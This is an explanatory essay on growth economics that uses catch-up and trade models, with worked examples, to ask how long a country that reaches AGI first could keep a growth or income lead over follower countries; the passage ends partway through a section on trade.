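# How long a leading country's growth advantage can last when its technology spreads through trade

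## What a growth lead is and how it is measured

New technology usually appears in one country before it reaches others. Growth economists model this with two economies, a leader at the technological frontier and a follower that is behind it but can copy, buy or learn what the leader has. The models describe how far ahead the leader gets and how quickly the follower catches up.

That old question is topical again because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people can. Economic models of AGI often assume capable robots too, so "work" includes welding and driving as well as writing and accounting. The question now is whether the gains from AGI would stay in the country that gets it first. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, considers whether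 the leading country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from a philanthropic funder, estimates what poorer countries lose if productive uses of AI reach them late. The first is about shares of world output and the second is about income per person, and a country can do well on one measure while doing badly on the other.

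### Growth lead, level lead and share of output

In this example, the leader has 100 million people who each produce $60,000 a year, and the follower has 400 million people who each produce $30,000. For now, "income" means output per person.

The leader has a level lead, with twice the follower's income. If both incomes grow at 2% a year, the leader will stay twice as rich, even though the difference in dollars will widen from $30,000 to about $60,000 after 35 years. Forethought makes the same point with real countries, noting that if the United States has eight times the output of the United Kingdom and both grow at the same exponential rate, that ratio will never change.

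The leader has a growth lead when it grows faster than the follower, so that the ratio of its income to the follower's rises. If the follower grows faster, as Japan and later China did relative to the United States for decades, the leader has no growth lead, though it can stay richer for a long time.

Share of output depends on headcount as well. The leader in the example produces $6 trillion and the follower $12 trillion, so the richer country accounts for only a third of their joint output. Here is how the measures move over ten years under four assumptions, with growth compounding continuously:

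| Ten years later, if... | Leader's income ÷ follower's | Log gap | Leader's share of joint output |
|---|---|---|---|
| both incomes grow at 2% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 33% |
| the leader's grows at 4%, the follower's at 2% | 2.44 | 0.89 | 38% |
| the leader's grows at 2%, the follower's at 4% | 1.64 | 0.49 | 29% |
| both grow at 2%, and the follower's population at 1% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 31% |

In the last row, the leader's share falls even though its lead in income and technology does not shrink. This matters for real forecasts. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026) projects that ending all future immigration would cut the American share of world output in 2100 from 14.4% to 9.2%.

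The log gap in the third column is the natural logarithm of the income ratio. Economists like it because its slope has a simple meaning:

change in log gap per year = leader's growth rate − follower's growth rate

In the second row, a growth lead of two percentage points adds 0.02 to the log gap each year, or 0.20 over the decade. If the log gap stays constant, the leader still has a higher level but is growing no faster than the other country.

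A small growth lead can produce a very large level lead over time. Coefficient Giving puts British income per person at roughly five times Mali's in 1800 and roughly 25 times today. The log gap therefore rose from 1.61 to 3.22 over some 225 years, an average growth lead of about 0.7 percentage points a year.

### Turning a gap into years

Suppose the follower travels exactly the same path as the leader, only D years later. Its income today is then the leader's income D years ago, and the log gap is whatever growth the leader has packed into the last D years. With steady growth at rate g, that is simply

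log gap = g × D

With 2% annual growth and a ten-year delay, the log gap is 0.20. Since e^0.20 is 1.22, the leader is 22% richer than the follower. The follower is 18% poorer than the leader, since 1 ÷ 1.22 is 0.82. Both percentages describe the same gap, so it helps to know which one a writer is using.

A steady delay produces no growth lead when the leader grows at a steady rate, because the follower stays behind but never falls further behind. A lead appears if the leader's growth speeds up while the delay stays the same. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the technical note behind the Coefficient Giving essay, builds its model on this case. It compares two paths for the same developing country, one with the delay and one without, which excludes every other reason the country might be poorer than the leader.

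The formula can also be rearranged to give the number of years a follower is behind, D = log gap ÷ g. A follower with half the leader's income is about 35 years behind at 2% growth. By the same arithmetic, Mali is about 160 years behind Britain, but it has mobile phones and antibiotics, which Britain lacked in the 1860s. A country can receive a technology quickly and still be poor because few of its firms use it, or because of war, bad government or a shortage of schooling. D expresses an income gap in years, and it measures how late the technology arrived only if late arrival explains the whole gap.

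### Why ideas can spread

Followers can catch up because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one firm's use of an idea doesn't stop another firm from using it. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) distinguishes nonrival goods from rival ones, such as a lathe or an hour of an engineer's time, which one firm can't use while another is using them. A design is nonrival because any number of factories can work from it at once.

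Romer's example is a computer disk drive. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design, builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers. It does not need another 10,000 hours of engineering, because the first design serves both plants. In symbols, if A stands for designs and X for all the rival inputs, then doubling X alone is enough to double output:

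F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X)

If the design work is doubled as well, output more than doubles. In the example, 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a drive with 50% more storage, so two factories would produce three times the original total storage.

The same argument applies if the second factory is in another country. That country, the follower, still has to find the $10 million and the 100 workers, but it can skip the engineering. Copying a discovery often costs the follower far less than the leader spent to make it.

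Skills are rival. Romer points out that the ability to add is tied to a particular human body, and that training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. Software is the clearest example of a nonrival good. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing. The chips and power stations that run it are rival. How easily AGI spreads will depend a good deal on whether the software or the machines turn out to be scarce. Coefficient Giving expects it to be the machines, which have owners and prices and take time to ship, so it expects poor countries to get AGI later.

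Romer's second distinction is excludability, the owner's power to keep others from using a good, whether by patent law, encryption or secrecy. Most commercially useful technology is nonrival and partly excludable. Others could use it without leaving the owner with less, but the owner has reasons to stop them or charge them. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from the economy that developed it to others, is therefore possible, but owners may resist it.

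Romer (1993), in *Idea gaps and object gaps in economic development*, applied the same distinction to poor countries. He compared two colleagues who ask a writer for help. One has a 1,000-page handwritten manuscript but no computer and no experience of using one. Helping her is expensive, because someone must buy the computer and someone must spend hours teaching her. The other has a computer but has accidentally deleted his manuscript, and he does not know that file-recovery software exists. Telling him takes a few seconds and saves him thousands of hours. Romer called the first colleague's problem an object gap and the second's an idea gap. He thought that much of world poverty came from idea gaps, and the ideas he had in mind were much more ordinary than laboratory science, such as how to manage stock, package food or run a payments system. He also saw why such easy help might not arrive.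 The writer could charge the desperate colleague $10,000, and the colleague, on learning how easy the job was, might decide never to deal with outsiders again.

### Goods crossing a border and knowledge crossing it

A follower can benefit from the leader's technology by buying the product or by learning to make it. These two routes have different effects on the measures above.

Suppose the leader invents a cheap new medicine. If the follower imports it, its people are healthier and may pay less than they did for the old treatment, but its factories are no more productive. Its gain depends on the price of the medicine relative to the price of its exports. If the follower instead gets the recipe and can make the medicine itself, its output per worker rises and the log gap narrows directly.

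Romer (2010), in *Which Parts of Globalization Matter for Catch-up Growth?*, argues that economists pay too much attention to trade in goods and too little to flows of ideas, and that the first is an imperfect substitute for the second. In the simplest textbook model of trade, a freer flow of ideas should reduce trade in goods. Countries trade because they are good at different things, so a follower that has learned to make what it used to import has less reason to import it. A country's trade figures can therefore be a poor guide to how much technology it is absorbing. In one of Romer's examples, which involves hardly any trade, Chinese authorities cut accident rates dramatically by adopting civil aviation rules that the United States had developed.

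The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Romer noted in the 1993 paper that imported machinery embodies many new ideas. A country that buys a modern loom also gets some of the loom-maker's knowledge, but not how to build looms.

### Why full automation could raise growth

The argument that AGI might give anyone an unusually large growth lead is a separate one about machines and labour.

In a warehouse with ten workers, the first few forklifts help a lot, but an eleventh would have no driver. Similarly, as long as an economy needs people for production, adding capital (machines, buildings, computers) to a fixed workforce raises output by less and less. In a standard textbook economy where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, doubling the capital stock raises output by only about 26%, while wear and tear doubles. Eventually all investment goes into replacing what has worn out, and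 accumulating capital no longer raises output. Rich economies have kept growing because technology has made each worker more productive, by around 2% a year, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in their literature review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

Now let machines do every task, including the task of building and repairing machines. This limiting case is full automation. The eleventh forklift drives itself. Doubling the machines doubles the output, and output is simply proportional to capital:

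Y = qK

where Y is annual output, K is the stock of machine capital and q is how much a unit of that capital produces in a year. If the economy invests a share s of its output, and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, then

change in K = sY − δK = (sq − δ)K

so that capital, and output with it, grows at the rate sq − δ. The number of workers has dropped out of the formula.

For example, if two dollars of machines produce one dollar of output a year (q = 0.5), the economy invests 25% of its output, and 5% of machines wear out each year, then growth is 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 7.5% a year, and the economy doubles in a little over nine years. If investment falls to 10% of output, growth is zero. Full automation removes the limit that labour sets, but the growth rate still depends on how productive the machines are and how much of their output goes into making more of them. If q keeps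 improving, the growth rate rises over time, which economists call superexponential growth.

The formula also implies that two fully automated countries with the same s, q and δ grow at the same rate, however unequal they are. A country that automates first has a growth lead until the other follows. After that it has a level lead, because it still has the machines it built in the meantime, and the follower can copy only their design.

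Whether AGI would bring any of this about is disputed. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration, and Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, observe that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude. The main reason for doubt is that machines would have to be able to do every task, which is a demanding condition. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out that growth rates have stayed fairly stable since the Industrial Revolution even though automation has continued throughout, whereas in the simple model they start from, growth rises steadily as machines take over more of the work. Their explanation is that tasks depend on one another, so the tasks people still do limit the gains from automating the rest.

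Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these tasks weak links. A desktop computer user today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, include weak links in a model fitted to American data and find that growth accelerates, but remarkably slowly.

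Limited supplies of land, energy and minerals could also slow growth. Trammell and Korinek take this possibility seriously but doubt that it would happen soon, because natural resources account for less than 5% of income and that share is not rising much. In the version of their model where land is in fixed supply and earns 5% of income, full automation still multiplies the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

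These economists disagree less about the endpoint than the spread of their estimates suggests. In Jones and Tonetti's more aggressive scenario, growth eventually explodes, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Much of the disagreement is about how close an economy will get to that point and how many decades it will take.

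## Catching up by copying

If growth in one country speeds up, how far the others fall behind depends on how fast they copy its technology and whether they copy faster when there is more to copy.

Most later work on this question starts from Nelson and Phelps's *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). Their evidence was that American farmers with more schooling took up new methods earlier. Schooling helped farmers follow the technical journals and tell promising ideas from bad ones, so it was sensible for less-educated farmers to wait until better-educated friends had used a method profitably. Nelson and Phelps proposed that the technology in use improves faster the further it is behind the best available, and the better educated the people in charge are. Later economists applied the same equation to countries, treating the leader's technology as the best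 available.

### How copying ends a growth lead

Write A_L for the leader's level of technology and A_F for the follower's. Each year the follower closes a fraction c of the distance between them:

change in A_F per year = c × (A_L − A_F)

Dividing both sides by A_F gives the follower's growth rate:

follower's growth = c × (A_L/A_F − 1)

If the catch-up speed c is 5%, a follower with half the leader's technology grows at 5% a year, and one with a quarter of it grows at 15%.

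Now let the leader grow at a steady rate g. If the follower is growing more slowly than g, the ratio A_L/A_F rises, and the higher ratio speeds the follower up. If the follower is growing faster than g, the ratio falls and the follower slows down. The ratio settles only where the two grow equally fast:

c × (A_L/A_F − 1) = g, so A_L/A_F = 1 + g/c

The follower's long-run growth rate is g whatever the value of c, so better copying narrows the gap but doesn't permanently speed up growth. In the table, c is 5%, and growth rates of 18% and 30% represent an AGI boom. The last column converts the gap into years with the formula D = log gap ÷ g.

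| Leader's growth | Settled ratio A_L/A_F | Years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 | 17 |
| 18% | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 6.5 |

A country that follows a fast-growing leader is fewer years behind than one that follows a slow-growing leader, because it has more technology left to copy and so copies faster. Its level of technology is still much further below the leader's, because the leader advances far more in each of those years.

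The growth lead can be very large while it lasts. Suppose the leader jumps from 2% growth to 30% when the ratio of its technology to the follower's has settled at 1.4. The lead is 28 percentage points at first. After five years the ratio is 4.1 and the lead has halved to 14 points. After ten years the ratio is 6.2 and the lead is under 4 points, and after twenty years the lead has almost disappeared. By then the follower is also growing at nearly 30% a year, though it has only a seventh of the leader's technology.

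These ratios describe technology. They apply to income per person only if the follower has as much capital, relative to its technology, as the leader has, and a poor country may have less.

Followers also invent things. If the follower's own innovation adds h to its growth rate each year, the settled ratio becomes

A_L/A_F = 1 + (g − h)/c

Nam and Kim (2025), in *Limits of Knowledge Spillovers*, derive this formula in other symbols, with public investment in knowledge as the source of h. They conclude that spillovers alone do not let a developing country catch up, because no finite c brings the ratio down to 1 while h is below g. With g at 30% and h at zero, a leader that halves c from 5% to 2.5% by guarding its technology raises the settled ratio from 7 to 13. But if the follower's own investment lifts h to g, the gap closes at any positive c. Nam and Kim therefore argue that protecting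 technology preserves a lead only if the leader also keeps investing heavily at home. Their model leaves out private research, which is a large omission because, as they acknowledge, businesses accounted for 78% of American research and development spending in 2022.

### When catch-up growth has a ceiling

The Nelson–Phelps equation gives unrealistic growth rates when the gap is very large. With c at 5%, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's technology should grow at 495% a year, far faster than any country has grown.

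Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a draft of a chapter that appeared in the *Handbook of Economic Growth* in 2005, compare it with a second equation, the logistic:

follower's growth = h + c × (1 − A_F/A_L)

The catch-up term can no longer exceed c. With c at 5%, a follower with half the leader's technology gets 2.5% a year from copying, and a follower with a hundredth of it gets 4.95%. The economic reason for the limit is that technology far more advanced than a follower's own may be hard to adopt. A fully automated warehouse, for example, is of little use to a country with cheap labour and an unreliable power supply.

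Setting the follower's growth equal to g gives

A_L/A_F = 1 ÷ (1 − (g − h)/c)

but only if g − h is less than c. If g − h is larger than c, the follower grows more slowly than the leader even when it is copying as fast as it ever can. The ratio then rises without limit.

Benhabib and Spiegel also give a family of equations that includes both versions. In the case midway between the two, catch-up growth is c times the log gap, and the ratio settles at e^((g − h)/c). When h is zero, this is the same gap that a fixed delay of 1/c years would produce, or 20 years when c is 5%. Nelson and Phelps had considered a fixed delay before preferring their other equation. They thought the delay should depend on how profitable the techniques not yet adopted were.

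Here are the settled ratios for all three, with c at 5% and no innovation by the follower:

| Leader's growth | Nelson–Phelps | Middle case | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 18% | 4.6 | 37 | rises without limit |
| 30% | 7.0 | 403 | rises without limit |

Which equation is right hardly matters when the leader grows at 2% a year, but at 30% it matters more than anything else in the calculation. If both followers start from where they settled at 2%, then after twenty years of 30% growth the leader has 7 times the technology of the Nelson–Phelps follower and about 277 times that of the logistic follower. The results differ so much because faster growth by the leader widens the gap, and the equations agree closely only when the gap is small.

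Benhabib and Spiegel tested these models against productivity figures for 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They estimated a parameter that equals −1 for the Nelson–Phelps model, 0 for the middle case and 1 for the logistic model. Their main estimates were 2.3 and 3.2. Neither differed significantly from 1, and both were above 0 at the 10% significance level, a fairly weak standard. When they used each country's average schooling over the period instead of its schooling in 1960, the estimate was close to 1 but too uncertain to rule out 0.

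In Benhabib and Spiegel's model, both h and c rise with education, so a country needs a minimum level of schooling for g − h to be less than c. They estimate that this minimum was an average of 1.78 years per adult in 1960. Twenty-seven countries were below it, and 22 of them fell further behind the United States in productivity over the next 35 years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they estimated the threshold from the same data, and they say it is not a formal test. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, but schooling had risen faster, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

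The evidence leans towards a ceiling on catch-up growth, but it comes from a period when the frontier was moving slowly. The poorest countries of 1960 show what happens to a follower far behind a slow-growing leader. Nobody has observed a well-educated, well-equipped follower behind a leader that grows at 18% a year. Such a follower might have a high c, and it would probably also invent a good deal itself. If c were 5%, the gap would settle under the logistic equation only if the follower's own innovation added more than 13 percentage points of growth a year against an 18% leader, or more than 25 against a 30% leader.

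### What a copy costs

Whether catch-up growth has a ceiling depends on how the cost of copying changes. Barro and Sala-i-Martin argue in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (1995) that followers converge because copying is cheaper than inventing, at least over some range. A follower copies the easiest ideas first. As fewer uncopied ideas remain, the next one costs more to copy, and the follower's growth slows.

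Benhabib and Spiegel restate the argument in a simplified form that shows where the ceiling comes from. The follower has an amount P to spend on copying for each idea it already uses, and copying one more idea costs v. Its stock of ideas therefore grows at the rate P/v. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's version the cost is

v = η × (A_F/A_L)^σ

where η and σ are positive constants. For a follower far enough behind, the cost is close to zero and growth can be as fast as you like, much as in Nelson and Phelps. To get the logistic equation, Benhabib and Spiegel change the cost to

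v = η ÷ (1 − A_F/A_L)

The cost of copying also rises as the follower gets closer to the leader, but it never drops below η, even for a follower far behind. This minimum cost limits how fast a follower can grow by catching up.

The floor is highest for technologies that need a lot of rival inputs. If an economy needs both software and power stations, the power stations set its floor.

Even without a floor, the gap can become enormous if copying costs fall too slowly as the follower drops further behind. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's version, with P held fixed, raising the leader's growth from 2% to 30% multiplies the settled ratio by 15 if σ is 1, and by 225 if σ is one half.

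Easy copying also has a downside for the world as a whole. Barro and Sala-i-Martin point out that when property rights in ideas are weak, leaders have too little reason to invent and followers too much reason to copy. So g and c are not independent, and a follower that copies very easily may be copying from a leader that is growing more slowly.

### Doing research in order to copy

Copying sounds like an alternative to research. In Howitt, in *Endogenous Growth and Cross-Country Income Differences*, it is a kind of research. Each country has many industries, some closer than others to the best technology in the world. From time to time a firm's research succeeds, and its industry jumps straight to the world's best. If n is the amount of research and λ is its productivity, jumps happen at a rate of λn a year in each industry. Average technology in the country then rises by

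λn × (A_max − A)

where A_max is the best technology anywhere and A is the country's average. This is the Nelson–Phelps equation with c equal to λn.

Howitt sets λn at 3.6% a year, using evidence on how quickly American companies lose value when they don't innovate. With 2% growth, the world's best technology settles at 1.56 times the average. With 30% growth and the same λn, it would settle at 9.3 times. The 3.6% figure describes the United States, so even a leading country's average industry is some way behind the best. A country that does no research has a c of zero and eventually stops growing. Countries that do some research all end up growing at the same rate, but at different levels.

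Howitt assumes that each advance costs more as technology gets more complex. To keep n constant, a country's research spending has to grow as fast as the frontier. Firms in the model are willing to pay, because the profit from reaching the frontier grows equally fast. But if the follower's income falls behind, research takes a growing share of it. When the ratio goes from 1.4 to 7, the share has to rise fivefold, other things equal, so a country that spent 3% of its output on research would have to spend 15%.

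If the follower instead keeps research at a fixed share of its own output, n falls in proportion to A_F/A_L. Substituting this into Howitt's equation gives the logistic equation, including its ceiling. Which formula applies therefore depends partly on how the follower sets its research budget. If research spending keeps up with the frontier, the follower settles at a finite gap however fast the leader grows, but if spending keeps up only with the follower's own income, the follower can fall ever further behind.

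*Cross-Country Income Differences and Technology Diffusion in a Competitive World* (Irmen, 2008) models a similar mechanism, in which firms absorb foreign knowledge as a by-product of their own innovation. A country that closes itself off has only its own inventions and falls behind permanently. Irmen's example is China's isolation from the fifteenth century onward. An open country also absorbs nothing from abroad if its people have too little education for innovation to be profitable, because its firms then don't innovate.

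In the textbook model, taught in Acemoglu's MIT course *14.452 Economic Growth* (2024), a dollar spent on adoption brings in more technology the further behind a country is. The parameter φ measures the strength of this advantage. Taxes, regulation or institutions can make adoption more expensive in some countries than in others. All countries grow at the same rate in the long run, but those with higher adoption costs have a lower level of technology. A country with twice the adoption costs of an otherwise identical one ends up with half as much technology when φ is 1, and a quarter as much when φ is one half.

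Faster frontier growth widens the gap in this model too, through interest rates. People who expect to be much richer later want a higher return before they will save. Higher interest rates make the future profits from an adopted technology worth less today, so firms adopt less. Under the simple assumptions that φ is 1 and the interest rate is the growth rate plus two percentage points, raising frontier growth from 2% to 30% makes the technology ratio eight times as large.

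Acemoglu acknowledges that equal long-run growth is a modelling choice. Countries have grown at very different rates over the last 200 or 500 years, but at more similar rates over the past 60 or so. Many models easily produce permanent differences in growth, so Acemoglu concentrates on the forces that prevent them. That is reasonable for teaching, but it means that models built this way aren't independent evidence that an AGI growth lead would fade. They show how it could fade if the forces of the past 60 years kept working at much higher speeds.

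### Followers with too little capital

In a recent paper, *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth*, Parello and Venturini examine whether a country needs a minimum amount of capital before it can learn from the leader at all. They measure a country's knowledge by its capital per worker, reasoning that firms learn by installing and running equipment. A follower's firms must pay to adapt the leader's knowledge before they can use it, and they pay more when the gap in capital is larger.

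Adopting the leader's technology is worthwhile only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. In Parello and Venturini's worked example, the leader must have between 1.05 and 84 times the follower's capital per worker. Above that range, adapting the technology costs more than it brings in, so the two countries grow separately and the more efficient one pulls away. Below it, there is too little left to learn to justify the expense, so even a very successful follower stops catching up when its capital per worker is about 5% below the leader's.

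In data for 1950 to 2019, they found a much lower cut-off. A larger capital gap went with faster catch-up growth as long as the United States had less than about 4.3 times the follower's capital per head, which means the follower needed roughly a quarter of the American level. Beyond that gap, they found no significant effect. Federico and Parello (2025), in *Productive Public Spending, Knowledge Spillovers and Convergence*, used a different statistical method on 110 countries and put the threshold at a fifth. The similar results are somewhat reassuring, though the two papers share an author and both measure followers against the United States.

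China's catch-up, one of the most important in modern history, is hard to reconcile with this threshold because it began far below it. In 1978 the United States had about 67 times as much capital per worker as China. Parello and Venturini chose the adoption cost in their worked example so that China would fall inside the band, but it was nowhere near a quarter of the American level. Federico and Parello offer a possible explanation. In their data, public investment raises growth only in countries that have not yet reached the threshold, so a government may be able to reach it by investing. Perhaps China did that. An average over a hundred or so countries may also be a poor guide to a large one with a determined government.

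The threshold would matter a good deal in an AGI boom. Consider a middle-income country with a third of the leader's capital per head, which puts it above the threshold of a quarter. If the leader's capital per head grew at 30% a year and the country's own at 2%, it would fall below the threshold in about fifteen months, even though its own capital was still growing. It is doubtful that the country would then lose the ability to learn from the leader. If learning depends on working ports, a reliable grid and competent engineers, the country would keep that ability however rich the leader became. It could lose it quickly, though, if learning depends on having equipment similar to the leader's. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in data from decades when American capital grew slowly.

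This work also suggests that a catch-up speed of 5% is too high for poor countries. Parello and Venturini cite an estimate that poor countries have recently been catching up at only 0.7% a year, and they set their model to match that slow pace. In their model, closing half the distance to the settled gap takes 169 years, compared with ten years in the Nelson–Phelps equation with c at 5% and g at 2%. If c is 1% instead, the Nelson–Phelps equation gives a settled ratio of 3 when the leader grows at 2%, and 31 when it grows at 30%.

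### When AI does the copying

All these examples hold c fixed while g rises as much as fifteenfold. That assumption is strange for AGI, which could help with copying as well as inventing.

In the Nelson–Phelps formula only the ratio of g to c matters. If AI multiplied both by fifteen, the follower of a leader growing at 30% would settle at the same 1.4 as before. That would need a c of 75%, fast enough to close half of a fixed gap in eleven months. With the leader at 30% and no innovation by the follower, smaller improvements in c would have these effects:

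| Catch-up speed c | Nelson–Phelps ratio | Logistic ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.0 | rises without limit |
| 10% | 4.0 | rises without limit |
| 40% | 1.75 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 1.4 | 1.7 |

There are good reasons to expect c to rise. Nelson and Phelps's less educated farmer waited because the technical literature was hard to judge. If an AI system could read it, work out which methods suited the farm and explain them, the farmer would have much less reason to wait. In Howitt's terms, AI would raise λ, the productivity of research. Faster growth in the leading country would also raise the reward for copying. In the Nelson–Phelps model, a 1% increase in c raises the follower's long-run technology by 0.29% when the leader grows at 2%, and by 0.86% when it grows at 30%. Governments and firms would therefore have far more reason to spend on schools, engineers and adoption, or on AI systems that did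 the same job.

But copying is also a series of tasks, and AI might speed up only some of them. A c of 5% corresponds to an average wait of 20 years. Suppose the follower spends ten of those years finding, understanding and adapting a technology, and the other ten building plants and power lines. If AI cut the first ten years to nothing, c would only double, to 10%. The settled ratio would fall from 7 to 4 under Nelson–Phelps, and under the logistic equation the follower would still fall behind without limit. To copy much faster, the follower would need machines that build quickly, which are among the things it is trying to get.

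A great deal depends on whose AI does the copying. A follower might have to rely on its own systems, which are behind the leader's, to make sense of technology that is getting more complex all the time. If its copying speed falls in proportion to A_F/A_L, the Nelson–Phelps equation again turns into the logistic one, because

c × (A_F/A_L) × (A_L/A_F − 1) = c × (1 − A_F/A_L)

AI-assisted copying would then raise the ceiling on catch-up growth without removing it, and a fast enough leader could still get away.

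If the follower can use the leader's best systems, its copying need not weaken as it falls behind, and c might even rise along with g. This is the most hopeful case for followers, but also the one in which they depend most on the leader, whose firms could raise the price of access and whose government could cut it off.

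## How trade changes relative prices and incomes

A country's income depends on how much it produces and the prices it gets for its products. A country that produces far more of something usually has to sell it for less. Trade can therefore limit a leading country's income advantage even if the follower copies none of its ideas.

### When each country makes its own good

Suppose the leader makes only cars, the follower makes only cloth, and people in both countries buy both. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between the two goods when relative prices change. In the standard model of demand, which Gancia and Zilibotti (2009), in *Technological Change and the Wealth of Nations*, apply to goods made by skilled and unskilled workers, relative prices depend on relative quantities:

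P_L/P_F = (Y_L/Y_F)^(−1/σ)

Here Y is a country's output and P is the price of its good. If σ is 4, doubling the leader's output lowers its relative price by 16%. Income is price times output, so multiplying both sides by Y_L/Y_F gives

leader's income ÷ follower's income = (Y_L/Y_F)^(1 − 1/σ)

If the leader produces 100 times as much as the follower and the elasticity of substitution between their goods (σ) is 4, the leader's income is about 32 times the follower's. If σ is 1, the two incomes are equal because the leader's relative price falls in proportion to the rise in its relative output.

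In the table, the two countries start out identical, then the leader's output grows 100-fold while the follower's stays the same. Purchasing power is how much of the two goods together a country can buy, as a multiple of what it could buy at the start.

| σ | Leader's income ÷ follower's | Follower's share of joint income | Follower's purchasing power | Leader's purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
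| 10 | 63 | 1.6% | 1.5 | 93 |
| 4 | 32 | 3.1% | 2.5 | 80 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.1% | 5.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 99% | 3.9 | 0.04 |

The follower's purchasing power rises in every row because its cloth buys more and more cars. Its GDP at constant prices doesn't rise, since it makes no more cloth than before. At σ = 4, its people become two and a half times as rich even though its share of income falls from 50% to 3%.

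The formula also applies to growth rates. If the leader's output grows at 30% a year and the follower's at 2%, the gap in output growth is 28 percentage points. The gap in income growth is 1 − 1/σ times that, or 21 points when σ = 4.

In the last row, growth makes the leader poorer. Bhagwati (1958) named this possibility in *Immiserizing Growth*. Dinopoulos (2005), in *Immiserizing Growth in Expanding Economies*, explains that an open economy can expand its capacity and end up worse off if its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, fall far enough. In the two-good case, the leader's growth lowers its income relative to the follower's whenever σ is below 1. Growth also lowers the leader's absolute income once its share of joint income is below 1 − σ. A government that understood this could tax exports or leave some of the cars unsold, so the danger is greatest where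 many competing firms each expand without regard to the world price.

All of this assumes that people in both countries have the same tastes, face the same prices and spend exactly what they earn, so trade balances. It also assumes that nobody owns assets abroad. If the leader's investors owned the cloth mills, they would receive much of the follower's gain. Finally, it assumes that all output can be traded, which isn't true of services such as haircuts.

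### How trade could equalise growth rates

The two-good formula takes output as given. If σ is above 1 and the leader's output keeps growing faster, the income gap widens forever. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, allow for the effect of falling prices on investment, and find that all countries end up growing at the same rate.

Every country in the model can accumulate capital without diminishing returns, like the fully automated economy with output Y = qK, and no country learns from any other. Without trade, the countries would grow at different rates forever. With trade, a country that builds machines unusually fast has more of its own products to sell, so their price falls. It still has to buy imported parts to build new machines, so a machine earns less relative to what a new one costs, and investment slows. In the rest of the world, demand for exports rises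 and investment becomes more profitable. The adjustment continues until all countries grow at the same rate.

In symbols, with p for the terms of trade and τ for the share of traded goods in production,

growth of capital = φ × p^τ − ρ

where φ is the return on capital when p is 1 and ρ measures people's impatience to consume. The terms of trade in turn depend on the country's income relative to the world's and on n, which measures how many different products it makes:

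p = (n ÷ relative income)^(1/(σ − 1))

For example, if impatience is 4% everywhere and most countries earn 10% on capital, those countries grow at 6%. A country with better investment policies that earns 11% would grow at 7% in isolation and pull ahead without limit. If it trades, its terms of trade fall until its return is back to 10%. With τ at 0.3 and σ at 2.6, the values that Acemoglu and Ventura use, its terms of trade fall by 27%, and the country ends up 66% richer than the others but growing at the same rate.

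The same values imply that a country closes about 1.1% of the gap to its long-run position each year, so closing half the gap takes around 60 years. If the whole world were growing at 30% instead of 2%, the same formula implies it would take about 16 years.

The model suits a world in which every country has automated. If only the leader has, the size of the follower's workforce still limits its growth. Suppose the follower's technology never improves, a third of its income goes to capital, it buys all its machines from the leader, and σ is 4. If the leader grows at 30% a year, the follower's output grows at only about 3.3%. But the price of its exports in terms of the leader's goods rises by 6.7% a year, so its purchasing power over those goods grows at 10%. Trade doesn't equalise growth rates in this case, but it gives the follower faster growth in purchasing power than most countries have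 today.

### Do export prices really fall when a country grows?

Acemoglu and Ventura looked for the price effect in data on 79 countries from 1965 to 1985. A simple comparison shows no relationship between growth and changes in the terms of trade. This does not refute the theory, because a country that develops better products can grow faster and charge more for them. To isolate the growth that came from accumulating capital, they used the fact that countries that start out poor for their levels of schooling and life expectancy tend to accumulate capital faster.

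For growth of this kind, an extra percentage point a year was associated with a fall of 0.6 points a year in the terms of trade, with a standard error of 0.27. Without the five OPEC members, the estimated fall was 0.62 points, but it was no longer significant at the 5% level. The 0.6-point estimate implies a σ of about 2.6, which would turn a 100-fold output gap into a 17-fold income gap. Estimates of σ for single industries mostly range from 2 to 10.

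They describe this evidence as preliminary, and it should carry only modest weight. The method assumes that a country's starting income affects its export prices only through growth, which is doubtful if poor countries sell different kinds of things from rich ones. Ourens (2018), in *Uneven Growth in the Extensive Margin*, found that economies that mainly export farm products don't fit the pattern. They have tended to grow slowly, which should have improved their terms of trade, but these got worse instead. Ourens argues that farming produces fewer new products than other sectors, so people who like variety gradually spend less of their income on farm products.

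Japan is an exception of the opposite kind, because it grew very fast between 1955 and 1965 without a fall in its export prices. Ourens cites the explanation that Japan kept adding new products to its exports, so it didn't have to sell ever more of the same ones.

### New goods for the leader, old goods for the follower

If each country makes many products, the price of each one depends on how much of that product reaches the market. The two-good formula then becomes

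relative income = (n_L/n_F)^(1/σ) × (Y_L/Y_F)^(1 − 1/σ)

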